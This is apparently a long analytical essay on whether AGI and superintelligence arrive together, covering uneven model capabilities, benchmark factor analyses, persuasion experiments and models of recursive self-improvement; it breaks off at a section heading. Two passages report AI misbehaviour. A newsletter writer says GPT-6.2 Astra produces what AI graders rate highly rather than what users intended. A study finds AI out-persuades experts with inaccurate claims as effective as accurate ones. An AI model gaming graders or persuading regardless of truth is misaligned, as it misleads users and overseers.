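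AI Impacts draws cautious conclusions from its case studies because most of them are board games, and general intelligence may behave differently. Differences between people may also be weak evidence of how hard it is to improve a mind. Harmful mutations make some brains work worse, much as breaking a random part makes a machine work worse, but knowing this doesn't help an engineer improve the machine. The case studies also predate current language models, and the only task in the table that isn't a game took three years. They are a poor guide to how many years AI will spend in the human range.

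### Reasons the human level might be special

AI progress might slow near the human level because the best human minds are already very good. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* argues that the human brain is large even by the standards of current AI, so going far beyond it on general tasks will often take a lot of resources, while specialized systems can get further with fewer. If this is right, AI could stay near the human level in general ability for a long time while quickly becoming superhuman in particular fields. The comment includes no figures, so this is more a hypothesis than a finding.

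Another argument is that the world becomes harder to predict the further ahead anyone looks, so past some point more intelligence doesn't help. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* acknowledges that such limits exist but argues that there is no reason to think people are close to them. It cites a forecasting tournament in which the best amateurs, most of whom had no special knowledge of the topics, outperformed professional intelligence analysts with access to classified data. These amateurs' predictions 300 days ahead were more accurate than other participants' predictions 100 days ahead. So the typical forecaster is well short of the limit, although the best ones may be closer to it.

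Genewein and colleagues give reasons to expect AI to surpass the human level. Developers can speed an AI system up, enlarge its memory, copy it along with everything it has learned, and pool the experience of many copies, and all of these advantages grow with more computing power. This is partly why they expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks already. AI Impacts describes the same effect in self-driving cars. By the time a car handles every situation well enough to replace a driver, it may be far better than any driver at noticing bicycles, so "human-level" would describe only its weakest necessary skill.

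### The abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues also discuss the best reason to expect the opposite, a hypothesis from their co-author Alexander Lerchner that they call the abstraction barrier. Current systems learn mainly from human writing, which already divides the world into human concepts. Lerchner argues that computation alone can't discover basic new concepts, because that takes an agent with experience who connects physical reality to symbols. A system that only recombines human concepts might become extremely fast and well-read without going beyond them.

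Genewein and colleagues propose a thought experiment in which a modern model is trained on as much text as today, but all of it limited to scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model would arrive at general relativity or quantum mechanics without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism to build on. If so, AI's rapid progress on benchmarks may show mastery of what people already know, and it need not continue at the same pace once AI has to discover something new.

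The comparison is a little unfair. No person before Newton could have worked out general relativity either, and developing it took many people, centuries of experiments and a series of intermediate concepts. A fairer test would let the model run experiments, record its results and train its successors. Nobody has run either test, so the thought experiment rests on intuition.

There is some evidence on both sides. The AlphaGo version that won 89 of 100 games learned only by playing against itself, so human play did not limit what it could learn. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and the system didn't have to discover what the game was about. Genewein and colleagues also cite AI programs that have found new algorithms and mathematical constructions, though a new construction is still far from a new basic concept such as force.

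Systems that learn by acting in the world might get past the barrier, but Genewein and colleagues expect this to be slow in some fields. An AI can propose a new physical law in seconds, but testing it can require a lengthy experiment, and faster computers don't speed up chemical reactions. Progress toward ASI could then depend on the pace of laboratory science.

If the barrier is real, it supports the sequential view by giving a reason for AI to stay near the human level, which the chess record doesn't provide. The barrier wouldn't prevent AGI, because the median person rarely invents a basic concept. It would prevent a single system from outdoing a whole field of scientists at discovery, so the period of AGI without ASI could be long. Genewein and colleagues add that large groups of AGI systems might still get well beyond the human level.

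### Whether near-AGI systems come first

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Yudkowsky disagreed in the late 2010s about what the world would look like just before AGI. Their disagreement is more about whether systems almost as good as AGI in every strategically important ability will exist before AGI does than about speed. People often summarize it as slow against fast "takeoff", which is misleading because even Christiano's "slow" version has most of the change happening within a few years.

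Christiano expects slightly worse systems to have already transformed the economy by the time AGI arrives. He thinks qualities such as how fast a system learns, and how complex the things it can learn are, will improve gradually, without a point at which general learning switches on. People on Yudkowsky's side expect the key abilities to come together more suddenly, so that the first AGI has no near-equivalent to compete with. The two views differ measurably on economic growth before very powerful AI appears. Christiano expects the world economy to be growing extraordinarily fast by then, while those who expect a fast takeoff usually imagine that it won't even have doubled in the previous four years.

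AI Impacts reviewed the arguments for a sudden jump and found none convincing, though it considers the question open. It measures a jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. On measures that people cared about and that were already improving, jumps of more than about ten years seem rare, and the group had verified only around five in the history of technology. The largest jump it shows for chess programs, in 2007, equaled a little over five years of earlier progress.

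One argument for a jump is that humans separated from other apes recently in evolutionary terms, yet are vastly more successful. A small improvement in AI near the human level might therefore also have enormous effects. AI Impacts replies that evolution wasn't selecting for science or engineering, and that AI developers, who do aim for these abilities, would probably get useful but inferior versions earlier. It also suspects that human success owes a lot to language and to many people sharing ideas, rather than to individuals being much cleverer.

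Another argument is that intelligence may depend on one simple idea, so AI would be of little use until someone found it and very powerful soon afterward. AI Impacts answers that people have invented many simple things, but large jumps are rare. A jump could still happen, and AGI might be unlike most technologies, but it is up to those who predict a jump to explain why.

Events since then fit Christiano's picture better on one point. General-purpose language models have been useful for years while falling well short of AGI, so partial generality clearly has value. That doesn't settle the dispute, because a model can be worth a great deal of money and still lack most of the strategic effect of an AGI.

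The answer may depend on which abilities arrive together. An AI that could pursue goals in unfamiliar situations, learn whatever it needed and design better AI would be very different from anything before it, and its arrival would be a turning point, as Yudkowsky expects. If the ability to design AI came before the other two, companies would use it as a tool, and AI progress would speed up before any single system had become an AGI, much as Christiano expects.

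## How uneven AI capabilities are, and how far they rise together

The parallel view requires AI capabilities to be uneven and to improve partly independently. Unevenness alone isn't enough, because a system could be far better at mathematics than at office work and still improve at both together, in which case breadth and depth would advance along a single path.

### Strengths and weaknesses of 2026 models

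Mathematics is AI's clearest strength. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard problems from the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, scores 97.6% on Tier 4, according to *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*, an opinion piece by an AI engineer in Entrepreneur. The median person would probably solve none of these problems.

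Astra's score on another test, ARC-AGI-3, depends on the harness, the software that assembles a model's prompts, gives it tools and manages its memory. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI into two-dimensional puzzle games without telling it the rules or the goal, so it has to work them out by exploring. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, reports a score of 62.7% with its Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. With a harness that uses OpenAI's own methods for managing memory, Astra scored 99.9%.

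OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. One setting keeps the model's earlier reasoning available while it plays. The other, compaction, condenses a long history so that it fits into working memory. In one game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard solved any level after the first, but Sol solved all six with both settings on.

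Astra is the same model in both runs, so the 37-point difference between its scores comes from how the harness manages memory. Developers can therefore fix some of an AI system's weaknesses by changing the setup, without training a new model. The 62.7% is the fairer figure for comparing Astra with other companies' models, because they can all use the Standard harness. Neither score shows that AI has solved long-term memory, since keeping track of a puzzle game is much easier than learning a job over several months. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports 100% for a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, but again only with a special setup.

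AI is much less reliable at long office tasks. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests AI agents on 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file an expense claim by following a tutorial, finding the right amount in messy receipts, and looking for evidence of the order in emails and a bank account. It must also react to a new email that changes the task and ask the user about an inconsistency. Two people completed each task to check that it was possible.

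The best agent in the original tests, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and scored 54.8% when given partial credit for finished steps. The same model scored 83.5% on an older version of the test, where a typical task takes a person about two minutes. The agents were good at individual steps such as clicking and coding, but they failed tasks because they forgot constraints, missed information that arrived midway, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check their work. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own errors.

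Completing a whole task is hard partly because the tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, and an agent has to pass all of them. If it passed each one 95% of the time, and its failures were independent, it would complete about a quarter of its tasks. At 99%, it would complete about three quarters. Real failures cluster in particular tasks; if they didn't, an agent with a partial score of 54.8% would complete almost nothing. But the calculation shows how a small gain in reliability can produce a large increase in completed tasks.

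Newer models do better, though the figures aren't directly comparable. Steel.dev, a website that collects published results, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7% full completion and 77.9% partial credit. Anthropic reported these scores itself, after modifying some tasks and the grading. In its launch post for Astra, OpenAI reported 72.6%, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but these are partial-credit scores on a subset of the tasks. Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulation, so it may already work faster than a skilled person, though it often fails to finish the tasks.

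### Superhuman persuasion through volume

AI already persuades people better than experts do in text conversations, even though persuasion looks like a social skill that AI would master late. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again.

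The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, got about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinions 4.6 points more than they did, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the AI's average. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the AI raised donations by 21 pence and canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

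The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes, much as chess programs won by searching more positions. It sent about 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took around 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practiced against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted persuasion, and accurate claims were no more persuasive than inaccurate ones. The AI's advantage may not carry over to settings where writing more doesn't help, such as a negotiation between colleagues who know each other well.

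The effects also faded. Among participants the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

### Gaps that are harder to measure

Some weaknesses are surprising given these strengths. Exame's *IA resolve questões de nível PhD, mas erra ao ler um relógio* (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index 2026, reports that a leading model solves graduate-level physics questions but reads analogue clocks correctly only about half the time. This may be because photos of clocks online mostly show a few times, such as ten past ten. The index came out in April, so newer models may do better.

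The latest models make fewer mistakes of this kind. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its release in November 2026. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he calls it "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", by a definition that requires the level of most human experts but only at intellectual tasks done on a computer. Fable wrote a research paper that he thinks is close to a real contribution. The paper ran to 182 pages because Fable answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. When he asked for a website about a famous literature course, the first version was accurate but joyless. Fable could fix such problems within minutes once told about them, but it didn't notice them itself. These are one person's impressions, and Mollick admits that nobody has fully checked the paper.

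Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, describes a sharper contrast in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He thinks GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants, a weakness he had believed no longer existed. If he is right, one ability can get worse from one version to the next while others improve, which is hard to explain if all abilities rise together.

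These results are good evidence that AI capabilities are uneven, but they can't be combined into a capability profile because the tests use different scales. Nobody can tell from scores of 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 and 41.7% on OSWorld 2.0 which ability is further from the human median. The ten-faculty tests that Burnell and colleagues proposed in March 2026 would solve this problem by comparing the AI with the same sample of adults on every faculty.

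### The model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

Despite these gaps, a model that does well on one test usually does well on others. Epoch AI relies on this pattern for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method, which predicts the score of a model m on a benchmark b with this formula:

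score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α_b determines how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

A program looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty wouldn't change any prediction, so the researchers fix the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language understanding, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. GPT-5 would score 50% and GPT-4 about 26% on a benchmark with difficulty 2.65 and slope 1. The method can also compare two models that never took the same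 test, as long as other models' scores link the tests they did take. The published index uses the same approach with newer data and a different scale.

Ho and colleagues fitted a formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The formula explains an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. This is impressive for one number per model, but the formula also uses two numbers per benchmark. It therefore has about 250 adjustable numbers, or one for every five scores, so some of the good fit is to be expected.

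Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, and at least one did worse on the coding test. Ho and colleagues see this as weak evidence that the companies have different priorities. They say that one number can't fully capture what a model can do, and that they used one because it was the simplest thing to try.

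### How much one factor explains

Researchers can study a similar question without assuming an S-shaped curve by using factor analysis or principal-component analysis. Both methods search for one or a few hidden quantities that would account for the differences between test-takers. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that, among people, the first component typically explains 40–60% of the variance in mental test scores. Psychologists call this component g, for general intelligence.

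Several groups have applied these methods to language models. Krakauer used 19 models with complete scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and science. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used 156 models. Ilić and Gignac used 591 in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) used tests in Danish. The earliest of these studies, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), used 29 models.

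| Study | Tests | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 10 | 75% |
| *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* | 8 | 75% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 12 | 65.6% |
| *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* | Tasks from one large benchmark | 33%, 31% and 17% for three factors |

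The last row has separate factors for comprehension, language modeling and reasoning, but models that are good at one still tend to be good at the others. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that comprehension has a correlation of 0.43 with language modeling and 0.51 with reasoning. Ilić and Gignac's percentage also doesn't show that a single factor fit their data poorly, and that they had to add a narrower one for knowledge, reading and writing.

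Krakauer thinks the common factor may be weakening. On a set of four tests, it explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models from September 2024 onward, when companies began releasing models specialized in step-by-step reasoning. A real decline would support the parallel view, because it would mean abilities have begun to separate. But the first figure comes from eight models and the second from four, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm anything. The study of 156 models, published in March 2026, still found one dominant factor.

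### Why a common factor leaves room for large gaps

A single factor can explain nearly all the differences between AI models even when none of them resembles a person. In this invented example, three models and a typical person take two tests.

| Test-taker | Mathematics | Reading clocks |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 10% |
| Newer model | 60% | 20% |
| Newest model | 80% | 30% |
| Typical person | 20% | 95% |

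Across the three models, every 20 extra points in mathematics come with 10 extra points in reading clocks, so one factor explains all the variance. The newest model is still far better than the person at mathematics and far worse at reading clocks. The analysis compares each model with the average model and does not use the person's scores.

These methods can't detect a weakness that all models share. GPT-4 and GPT-5, for example, both scored zero for long-term memory storage in the ten-domain AGI score. If every model in a study scored zero on a test, or every model got full marks, the scores would have no variance to explain, so the test couldn't weaken the common factor.

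Epoch's formula has a similar limitation. D_b is how hard a benchmark is for AI models, and people would often rank the benchmarks differently. In *OSWorld 2.0*, for example, tasks that people find easy often remained hard for agents.

### How the choice of tests and models inflates the factor

The share of variance also depends on which tests go into the analysis. Suppose mathematics and clock reading don't correlate at all. With one test of each, the first component explains 50% of the variance. With five nearly identical mathematics tests and one clock test, it explains 83%, though the two abilities are still uncorrelated. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* warns that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing, and proposes tests of more distinct, basic abilities. The problem may be worst in small sets. Krakauer's 90% comes from five tests, none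 of which involves images, long projects or learning on the job. Elsewhere in the same data, a coding test and a hard knowledge test correlate at only 0.04.

The choice of models can also inflate the correlations between abilities. Among schoolchildren aged 5 to 18, height and vocabulary correlate strongly because both increase with age. Krakauer points out that a sample of AI models has the same problem, since early models are bad at everything and late ones are good at everything. Most models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and companies work to improve their scores on popular benchmarks. For all these reasons, the gap between 90% for AI and 40–60% for people doesn't show that AI is more "general".

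Model size probably explains another part of the common factor, because larger models may be better at most things. In the 29-model study, comprehension correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count. In Ilić and Gignac's much larger sample, size explained about 25% of the variation in the general factor.

The common factor in models' scores is good evidence that their abilities have risen together, but weak evidence that progress in one ability improves the others. Companies have been training their models on mathematics, code, writing and images all at once, which would make scores rise together even without any such effect. Measuring the effect would require improving one ability in isolation and checking how the others change.

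### Whether the unevenness will last

Mollick has been writing about the "jagged frontier" of AI since GPT-4 was a leading model. In *Superhuman?*, published on One Useful Thing, he compared AI to an alien intelligence whose abilities are uneven even within one job. It could give good medical diagnoses but make simple arithmetic mistakes in a prescription. He also found a correlation of 0.89, across ten models, between users' preferences and scores on a broad knowledge test, and concluded that some underlying ability shows up in many measures. Both observations can be true, for the reasons above.

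The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney, as saying that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". They argue that AI vastly exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do. They are right that people and AI don't share a ladder, and the factor studies don't contradict them, because those studies include no people. But AI models seem to have something like a ladder of their own. Their point is also weak evidence about the future, since an AI could climb a different ladder and still end up better than people at everything.

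The economist Robin Hanson argues in Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* that uneven AI capabilities will have lasting effects. He bets that an AI that becomes superintelligent in a few key areas won't easily learn the rest, so developers will have to work on a great many areas separately. He suspects that smarter people mostly have better brain hardware, rather than a few general tricks for learning. If so, an AI that improved itself explosively in mathematics and coding wouldn't learn most other tasks much faster, and would still take decades to spread through the economy.

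Hanson's economic evidence is less convincing than his question. He would expect programmers' total wages to rise if AI made them much more productive, and he notes that they haven't noticeably risen. One reader replies that companies have had only about a year to react and haven't yet been through a full round of hiring plans. Another points out that colleagues still have to understand and approve whatever an AI produces. Such slow adoption would hide an increase in AI ability from the wage data, whether the increase was broad or narrow.

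The persuasion experiments count somewhat against Hanson. With instructions but no special training, general-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 beat professionals. But written persuasion is similar to the text language models learn from, and Hanson attributes their good writing to huge databases of human writing. A job for which little data exists would be a stronger test.

Hanson also mentions a common explanation for the unevenness, that AI improves fastest where a computer can check the results, as in mathematics and coding. If that is right, office work with a clear end state, like the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*, should improve quickly once developers build enough realistic practice environments, and the newer scores suggest this is happening. Taste and an understanding of what the user wants should take longer, which fits the complaints of Mollick and Mowshowitz. These skills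 could improve sooner if AI graders can stand in for human ones, but Mowshowitz warns that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader rates highly, which may not be what the user intended.

Epoch's formula implies that the gaps will eventually close if capability, the common factor, keeps rising, because scores on every benchmark then approach 100%, however difficult the benchmark is. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gain about 0.55 units of capability a year. At that rate, on a benchmark with the same slope as WinoGrande, a leading model that now scores 12% would reach 50% after about 3.6 years and 88% after about 7.3. This is only an extrapolation, and it assumes that the benchmark measures an ability that rises with the common factor.

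An AI's weakest abilities can catch up with people's while its strongest move further ahead, so reaching human level across the board doesn't make its abilities even. Because benchmark scores can't go above 100%, they would converge near the top even if the underlying abilities were spreading apart. Astra's 97.6% on Tier 4 leaves almost no room to show further progress in mathematics, whereas a score of 41.7% in office work leaves plenty.

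Mollick now finds the jagged phase exciting but wonders "a bit anxiously, how long it will last" (quoted in Downes, 2026, *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*). If AGI requires sufficient ability in every domain, it won't arrive until the last gap closes. Bostrom suggests that this may be continual learning. He compares using current AI to working with a brilliant, well-educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

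## How AI research done by AI links the frontiers

An AI system that can't learn on the job could still help people build one that can. It could write the code for a new training method, run the tests and fix the errors, while people decide what to try. This links the frontiers strongly, because superhuman skill at a few research tasks could improve many other abilities before any system is an AGI.

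### From one research skill to many abilities

Making training software run faster is a plausible early superhuman skill, because a computer can time each version and check that it still gives the right results. An AI that did this much better than any engineer could start the following chain:

1. The AI rewrites the software so that the same chips do twice as much training per day.
2. The developer spends the saving on a bigger training run.
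3. The new model is better at many things, including some that have nothing to do with software, because a general-purpose model learns from text, images and code together.
4. The developer gives the new model research tasks that the old one did badly, such as planning experiments, and the chain starts again from a higher level.

Step 3 is the least certain, because some weaknesses, like GPT-5's lack of long-term memory, persist despite large gains in other areas. If fixing a weakness requires a new idea, cheaper training helps only by letting researchers test more ideas.

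Software is only one source of progress. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency about 3-fold. The efficiency gain means that developers need a third as much computing power each year to reach the same performance. Multiplying the three rates gives the growth in "effective compute", which is about elevenfold a year.

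If AI doubled the pace of software research, efficiency would grow ninefold a year instead of threefold, and effective compute would grow about 34-fold instead of about 11-fold. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Epoch's capability index rises roughly with the logarithm of computing power. On that scale, total progress would be only about 45% faster, because hardware and spending would contribute no more than before.

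### The bottleneck formula

Doubling the pace of research is itself harder than making an AI superhuman at some research tasks. Suppose AI takes over a fraction f of a project, measured by the time that work used to take, and does it s times as fast. If the tasks follow one another, the whole project speeds up by this factor:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

| Share automated (f) | Speed-up if AI is 100 times as fast | Speed-up if AI is infinitely fast |
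|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | About 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | About 9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | About 50 | 100 |

An infinitely fast AI that does 90% of the work is much less useful than a merely fast one that does 99%. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into this limit, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. As Claude produced more code, the people reviewing it became the constraint.

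The formula supports the sequential view if the remaining tasks need general ability. Suppose AI does all the coding and testing, which used to take 90% of the time. The other 10% consists of choosing problems, noticing that a result is misleading, and learning from months of failed attempts. If an AI needs the breadth of an AGI to do these tasks, extra skill at coding can't speed up research more than tenfold. The jump from 9 to 100 would then require AGI, and ASI may require that jump.

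But a ninefold speed-up would already be enormous and would bring AGI much closer. Automating the last tenth of AI research might also require much less than AGI, since good judgment about experiments is only one part of general ability.

Genewein and colleagues point out that, even after AGI arrived, research would have to wait for large experiments and better chips. If waiting took up a tenth of a project, AGI could speed it up at most tenfold. In that case, AGI would not be the turning point that the sequential view expects.

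The formula is probably too pessimistic in assuming a fixed list of tasks. When code takes almost no effort to produce, researchers can build ten versions of an idea and compare them, instead of thinking hard about which one to build. The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers a future in which people keep control of the direction while companies of 100 do the work of 10,000 or more. People could then do at most 1% of the work, so nearly all research judgment would have to be automated or unnecessary.

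### When progress feeds itself

The bottleneck formula gives the speed-up from one AI system of fixed ability. With recursive self-improvement, that ability rises as research speeds up. Whether this feedback loop strengthens or weakens depends on how quickly new improvements become harder to find.

Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. With R for research effort, it can take this form:

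Ȧ = R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency and Ȧ is how fast it improves. The exponent λ measures how much extra research effort helps. If λ is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the rate of discovery, perhaps because researchers get in each other's way. The exponent β measures how much harder research gets as A rises.

In the simplest case, AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Doubling A then lets the developer run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. Substituting A for R and dividing by A shows that the growth rate, Ȧ/A, is proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises over time if λ is greater than β, or equivalently:

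λ/β > 1

The return to research is the percentage by which efficiency grows, over the long run, for each 1% growth in research effort.

For example, suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, the return is 2, and the next two doublings take about 8.5 and 6 months. If λ is 0.5 and β is 1, the return is 0.5, and the next two doublings take about 17 and 24 months. AI does all the research in both cases, but progress speeds up in the first and slows down in the second. In the first case, efficiency would become infinite after about 41 months, so the model must stop applying before then. Genewein and colleagues expect shortages and delays to bend such a curve into an S-shape, but nobody knows when.

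Before AI does all the research, the condition has two more factors:

(λ/β) · e₁ · e₂ > 1

Here e₁ is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1%, and e₂ is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. A low value for any factor can stop the acceleration. AGI isn't part of the condition, so a system that is far from general could satisfy it, and an AGI could fail to if ideas were running out quickly enough. Good expected machines designing machines to lead to an explosion, but he didn't account for ideas running out.

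Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on Epoch's index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. The actual figure since the launch of coding agents seems to be about 9%, though it has been rising. The 9% is based on engineers' reports of their own productivity, so the true figure could easily be 15% or higher.

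"Self-sustaining" is a strict standard here because it requires progress to accelerate without any more people or chips. AI companies keep adding both, and better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips, which creates another, slower feedback loop. AI progress can therefore accelerate for years without being self-sustaining.

The length of each cycle matters too. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the loop by its gain, how fast the frontier gets harder, and the delay before an improvement leads to better research. A new training method doesn't help with research until someone trains a model with it and puts that model to work. If that takes six months, even a strong loop will look like ordinary progress for a while.

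### Whether the loop lifts every ability

The simple model treats capability as one number, which hides the issue that divides the sequential and parallel views. Cunningham and colleagues therefore split capability into "narrow" capabilities, which improve algorithms, and "broad" capabilities, which matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into research.

Algorithms could therefore improve faster and faster without a similar acceleration elsewhere. This would happen if each gain in efficiency improved broad capabilities less than the last, perhaps because data about ordinary jobs remained scarce. Cunningham and colleagues add that the line between narrow and broad is a simplification. More realistically, mathematics and most programming might also improve quickly because their results are easy to check, while other capabilities lag, leaving AI's abilities very uneven.

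Even the narrow acceleration could be brief. Suppose training has two necessary steps that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The total computing power needed falls only by about half, as in the bottleneck formula when f is 0.5. Some steps also have a natural limit. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's theoretical speed, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip.

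In the original three-domain example, each ability improved at a fixed rate. Suppose instead that the system's help with research changes these rates from year 1, when it matches a large group of experts in mathematics and software. The dates below use the every-domain rule.

| What happens from year 1 | AGI | ASI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coupling | Year 2 | Year 5 | 3 years |
| All rates double | Year 1.5 | Year 3 | 1.5 years |
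| All rates double, then double again at AGI | Year 1.5 | Year 2.25 | 9 months |
| Only mathematics and software double | Year 2 | Year 5 | 3 years |

In the second row, learning on the job is at level −1 in year 1 and then gains two levels a year, so it reaches 0 in year 1.5 and 3 in year 3. Coupling brings both dates forward and halves the length of the AGI stage between them. AGI still comes first, as it must under a single rule.

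The last row has the same dates as the case with no coupling, because learning on the job determines both dates. By year 2 the system is at level 5 in mathematics and 7 in software, but only at the median human's level in learning. So even an extremely powerful loop won't bring AGI closer if it doesn't speed up the slowest ability.

The third row is closest to the usual story of an intelligence explosion, in which AGI greatly speeds up the research that leads to ASI. Even in this row, some of the acceleration comes before AGI and determines when AGI arrives.

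### Three kinds of self-improvement

People disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement. Some apply the term to any technology that helps improve itself, while others reserve it for AI that designs its successor without human help. Genewein and colleagues include partial forms and divide the process into three kinds by analogy with human evolution.

Genewein and colleagues call improvement through code and designs "genetic". In this kind of improvement, AI systems write better training algorithms, search for better model architectures, or help to design chips. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model proposes programs and a computer tests them, has found faster ways to multiply matrices, which is much of the work in training. Genewein and colleagues think genetic improvement could matter far more for AI than genetic change has for people since our species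 appeared, because people can barely edit their own genes, whereas an AI developer can rewrite everything about the next system. Genetic improvement could also affect every ability an AI system has, because they all depend on the same training process.

In "memetic" (cultural) improvement, later systems learn from what earlier ones produced. AlphaZero reached superhuman level at chess this way. Its neural network suggested promising moves, a search looked further ahead and found better ones, and the developers trained the network to predict the results of the search. The improved network made the next search better, though the basic design never changed.

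This kind of improvement depends on having a way to recognize good results. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that models trained repeatedly on their own unfiltered output stop improving and can get worse. Data made by AI should therefore help most in domains where computers can check answers, which are mostly the domains where AI is already strong.

"Cooperative" improvement comes from division of labor. Even with every physics book available, Einstein couldn't have worked out general relativity if he had spent his days farming. Specialization saves effort, and a group can reinvest what it saves in more members and further specialization. Genewein and colleagues doubt that today's groups of AI systems gain much this way. Most consist of copies of one general model with different instructions, so they save time by working in parallel rather than by specializing.

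None of the three requires an AGI to start. Genewein and colleagues think weak versions are already under way, with people still involved. They also suspect that the lack of good tests could stop the process. Developers can measure whether a program runs faster, but nobody has a quick, reliable measure of general intelligence above the human level. If developers can't tell whether a new system is better overall, they may improve whatever they can measure, which would widen the gap between the system's strengths and weaknesses.

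### Competition for compute

Progress on one frontier can also slow another, because both use the same chips. A company that uses its computing power to train a model to write proofs can't use it for long practice runs of office work. It also has to divide its chips among training new models, running AI researchers and carrying out the experiments they suggest.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. AI systems doing research would probably propose more experiments. If there are ten times as many ideas to test on the same chips, most will have to wait, unless the AI is also better at predicting which ideas will work. One attempt to measure whether research labor can replace experiments was inconclusive.

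In the three-domain example, suppose the company moves chips from learning on the job to software research, so that learning gains only half a level in the first year. If the move speeds up research and all rates then double from their original values, AGI arrives in year 1.75 and ASI in year 3.25. Both dates are three months later than with free coupling, but earlier than with no coupling. If the speedup never comes and learning stays at half a level a year, AGI arrives in year 4 and ASI in year 10, so developing superhuman skill in software would have delayed AGI by two years.

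Companies have commercial reasons to make this trade, because customers pay for coding agents now, while the benefits of continual learning are uncertain. But revenue from specialized products also pays for more chips, which can later be used for general training. Outsiders can't tell which effect is larger. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much AI companies spend on running AI for research, and they ask companies to publish it.

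### How much research AI does now

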